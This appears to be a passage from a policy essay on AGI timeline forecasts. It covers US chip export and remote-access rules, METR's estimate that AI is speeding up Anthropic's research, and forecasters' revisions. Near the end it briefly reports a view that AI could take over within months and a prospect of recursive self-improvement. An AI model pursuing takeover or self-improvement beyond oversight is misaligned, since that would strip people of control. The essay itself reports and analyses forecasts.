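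The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sold there would end up in China. The firm noted predictions that Congress would intensely scrutinise the administration's chip policy.

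BIS said in its release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its publication. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule was also an exception to the practice Ball had described a year earlier, in which Trump's White House generally left such rules to the Commerce Department. The White House evidently cared about this rule, but the reason could have been China, Congress or AGI.

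The rule makes sense on any AGI timeline as long as the earlier controls do, since restricting shipments achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips in Malaysia. Support for closing the gap was also broad. Introl reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, and a majority that large is unlikely to have depended on a shared forecast of when AGI will arrive.

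The administration opened the way to H200 sales in January and restricted rentals in November. The November rule could have followed, without any new forecast, from a concern about remote use that BIS already had in January, when it required applicants to list remote users connected to China and several other countries. It could also reflect a change of mind, since AI had advanced a great deal in between and Mythos had alarmed the White House in April.

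### The decisions compared

| Decision | Official reason | What officials said about AGI | Sensible if AGI is decades away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | China's weapons, military modernisation and surveillance | Sullivan did not mention it in his 2022 speech; in 2025 Buchanan said the controls bought "space" | Yes |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying trusted countries | Sullivan called the next few years decisive but gave no date for AGI | Mostly, though the control on weights is less clear |
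| Withdrawal of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Burdens on companies and harm to foreign relations | Sacks called AGI overhyped three months later | Yes |
| H20 and H200 sales, 2025 to 2026 | For the H200, American superiority and leadership in AI | Sacks's post came between the two decisions | Yes, and harder to defend if AGI is near |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Stopping evasion of existing controls | Trump praised "super intelligence" but gave no date for AGI | Yes, if the earlier controls are |

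All five decisions would make sense to someone who thought AGI was decades away, though the officials who made them may not have thought so. China is a military rival that uses advanced chips in weapons, and this justifies most of what a government would do if it expected AGI in 2028.

Most real measures to prepare for AGI have other uses, unlike those in the earlier calculation. Suppose a measure costs *C* and is worth *M* even if AGI does not arrive during its useful life. If AGI does arrive in that period, which has probability *p*, the measure brings an extra benefit *B*. The measure is worthwhile when *M* + *pB* is greater than *C*.

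Suppose chip controls cost 10 and would bring an extra benefit of 40 if AGI arrived while they were still slowing China down, which has probability *p*. An official who values keeping chips out of Chinese weapons at 12 should support the controls even if *p* is zero, while one who values it at only 2 should support them only if *p* is above 20 per cent, because (10 − 2) ÷ 40 = 0.2. If *p* is above that threshold, both officials should support the same rule, and both can truthfully give weapons as a reason.

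Selling chips, by contrast, is worthwhile only when *p* is low enough. If a sale gains 4 but would lose 40 if AGI arrived while China was using the chips, *p* must be below 10 per cent. But an official who expects to lose only 5 in that case, perhaps because the United States would stay ahead anyway, should sell at any probability below 80 per cent. The H200 decision therefore helps narrow down when officials expected AGI only if we also know how much they thought the chips mattered.

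### What kind of decision would reveal a timeline

A decision would be much more revealing if *M* were close to zero and *C* were large, as with an expensive measure that had a short useful life and would be wasted unless AGI arrived soon. For example, a government might spend $30 billion in 2027 on chips that it kept idle for emergency work on controlling AGI, knowing they would be outdated by 2031. Officials who expected AGI in 2045 would have no reason to buy them yet.

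The European Commission's gigafactories come fairly close, since they are expensive, their chips will age quickly and the Commission cited AGI when it proposed them. But companies and researchers can use them for ordinary AI from the first day, so *M* is large. Nationalising the leading AI companies, as the LessWrong commenter proposed, would be a clearer signal, because it would be very expensive and disruptive, and hard to explain if officials expected AI to remain an ordinary industry for decades.

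Cancelling a long-term project would be just as informative. If a defence ministry cancelled a submarine due in 2042 and explained that AGI would make the design obsolete before launch, the public would learn that the ministry expected AGI before 2042, even if it never published a forecast.

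## How the spoken forecasts stand in December 2026

Governments have not made decisions that would imply a date for AGI, so their actions cannot show whether officials' bold statements or the cautious documents were closer to the truth. Events can show this, but slowly. Only one dated forecast by a named official is about to expire. In May 2025, von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning "next year".

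### The forecasts and their deadlines

| Speaker | Date | Capability as worded | Period | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen | May 2025 | AI will "approach human reasoning" | 2026 | Passes on one reading, fails on another |
| Buchanan | March 2025 | Something like AGI, "quite likely" | By January 2029 | Open |
| Sullivan | August 2025 | Transformative AI is "a distinct possibility" | Next couple of years | Open, but cannot fail |
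| Sacks | August 2025 | "Doomer narratives were wrong" about one model racing to superintelligence | None | Cannot be scored |
| Ball | September 2025 | Superintelligence, 80 to 90 per cent likely | By September 2045 | Open |
| IST survey (median) | April to July 2026 | "Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains" | 2032 | Open |

Sullivan's forecast cannot be proved wrong, because something can be a distinct possibility and still not happen. The Biden memorandum's sentence on future AI cannot be proved wrong either, because it uses the word "may". The memorandum's statement that the drivers of progress "show little sign of abating" was slightly more open to being proved wrong, and it has held up well.

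### AI progress in 2026

The length of the software tasks that AI can complete grew quickly in 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability as of 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

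AI's growing share of AI research matters most for the forecasts that are still open, because it could speed up everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

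According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff have since examined the company's records. They worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

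The published part of METR's case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

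Better evidence may exist, but the public cannot see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

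AI still falls short in important ways. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone has already defined success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about AI that can design and develop its own successor without people.

### Did AI "approach human reasoning"?

Whether von der Leyen's forecast came true depends on what "approach human reasoning" means. If it means only that AI would get closer to human reasoning, almost any progress would have made it true, and the year she gave adds almost nothing.

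On a more demanding reading, the forecast was that AI would match capable people on hard reasoning problems with clear answers, and this came true. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and by May 2026 it could usually complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The Olympiad result also met the earlier deadline of February 2026, in the version of the forecast that von der Leyen attributed to other people in Paris.

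The forecast fails if "human reasoning" means everything people can work out, including what to do when the goal is unclear. METR's estimate does not cover tasks with unclear goals, and people at Anthropic still led most of the company's research in August. A defender of the forecast could reply that AI leading a quarter of the work is close enough to count as approaching.

Her comparison supports the broad reading, since the old date of 2050 resembles researchers' forecasts for machines that can do nearly everything people do. But the word "approach" supports a weaker one. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *President of European Commission expects human level AI* (2025) suggested taking her remark as a general shift towards shorter timelines, based on what experts were saying, rather than as a prediction. On that reading the remark has held up, but no one can score it as a forecast.

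She could have avoided the problem by naming a test. If she had said that AI would win gold at the Olympiad by the end of 2026, anyone could now check whether she was right.

### Being right and having good grounds

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen in November 2025 called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". Whether it was inaccurate now depends on how it is read, and on the narrower reading the scientists were wrong. Their charge that it was unscientific was about her evidence, and nothing AI did in 2026 could improve the evidence the Commission had in May 2025. If anything, the ambiguity supports that charge, because a forecast that is true or false depending on the interpretation is hard to call scientific.

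Their advice to rely on independent experts looks less safe than it did. If the Commission had ignored Altman and Amodei and consulted professional forecasters with nothing to sell, it would have heard that progress, at least in mathematics, would be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning the Mathematical Olympiad gold that it went on to win. Experts on the subject had given it 8.6 per cent.

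Those forecasters may still have had good grounds for their predictions, which they made in a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT came out. Events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 tries. Repeated errors in the same direction would be more worrying, and a later forecast already looks low. In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, again with 80 per cent reliability. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published its figure for Mythos before the survey closed, so most of the increase experts expected by December had already happened.

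The boldest forecasters have also made mistakes, in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened in 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. They could make this comparison because their scenario included numbers for the intermediate steps, which no official in the table provided.

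So the record only partly favours bold forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) noted that the great majority of forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. AI has since progressed faster on software tasks than the panel expected, but superintelligence has not arrived.

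Buchanan's grounds are harder to assess than von der Leyen's. He said he had seen clear trend lines, and progress since March 2025 is what we would expect if he had, but he never identified them. If his date proves right, that could be because he read the trends correctly or because other things sped AI up. For example, METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, and he may not have foreseen them.

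### How the open forecasts look now

METR's estimate makes Buchanan's forecast more likely to come true. About 25 months remain until January 2029. If Anthropic keeps up twice its earlier pace, it will make as much progress in that time as it would have made in 50 months before. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, the equivalent is about 33 months, and at the top it is 75. Nobody knows how much progress AGI requires, but there will probably be more by January 2029 than Buchanan could have counted on when he spoke.

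His forecast is hard to score for the same reason as von der Leyen's. He expected "something like" AGI, and a generous reader could say that the best models of 2026 already qualify. If systems in 2029 replaced only "key parts" of people's jobs, a strict reader could still say they don't qualify, even though his forecast allowed for that.

Ball's main forecast has almost 19 years left, so events in 2026 provide little evidence about it. But they do bear on his reason for expecting gradual change, which was that a shortage of computing power would limit AI's effect on AI research for at least five years. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR as having observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so Ball and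 other outsiders would have to take this evidence against his argument on trust.

The forecasts may get harder to score as their deadlines approach. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A forecast can also fail because people believed it and acted on it. Amodei has called for companies to slow the pace of frontier development together. If they did, and AGI then arrived in 2031, Buchanan would be wrong about the date even if he had been right about the trends.

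### Who has changed their mind

The average forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have risen only a little. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points to 8.06 and the superforecasters' by 0.39 to 7.89. But some individuals changed their estimates more: across the panel, 15 per cent raised theirs by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a point.

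The panel's dates for AGI are far later than those in the IST survey. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. But the Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard. The system must be on sale to the public and cost no more than five times as much as the people. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it did.

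The experts were less confident than even the 2050 date suggests. They gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and 2050 is their median date if it does. Their overall probability of AGI is therefore about 20 per cent by 2039, nearer to 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and about 60 per cent only by 2065. A 20 per cent chance would still justify the cheaper precautions in a government's plan, if the plan ran to 2039.

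Much larger revisions followed METR's report in November, six months after the panel answered. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

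This group has changed its dates repeatedly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. At that time, their most aggressive model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of the degree of AI-driven acceleration that they inferred from METR's report three months later. A government that had published their August dates in a strategy would have had to revise it by the winter, which is the kind of problem that Ball's approach avoids.

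Other people changed their forecasts too. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. This puts 2027 at the early end of what they think possible, which is a weaker claim than saying superintelligence will probably arrive next year.

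Mowshowitz (2026) collected more examples in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thought many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along.

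These revisions all draw on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest single influence on their new dates, and Mowshowitz presented the other changes as responses to it too. An official who heard from all of these people in November would mostly have been hearing about one investigation of one company, with most of the best evidence removed. METR had seen that evidence, while the Commission could not say the same of the evidence behind the forecast it took from chief executives. But anyone in government who now adopts a date of 2027 because of these revisions will struggle, as von der Leyen did, to produce the supporting documents if someone asks for them.
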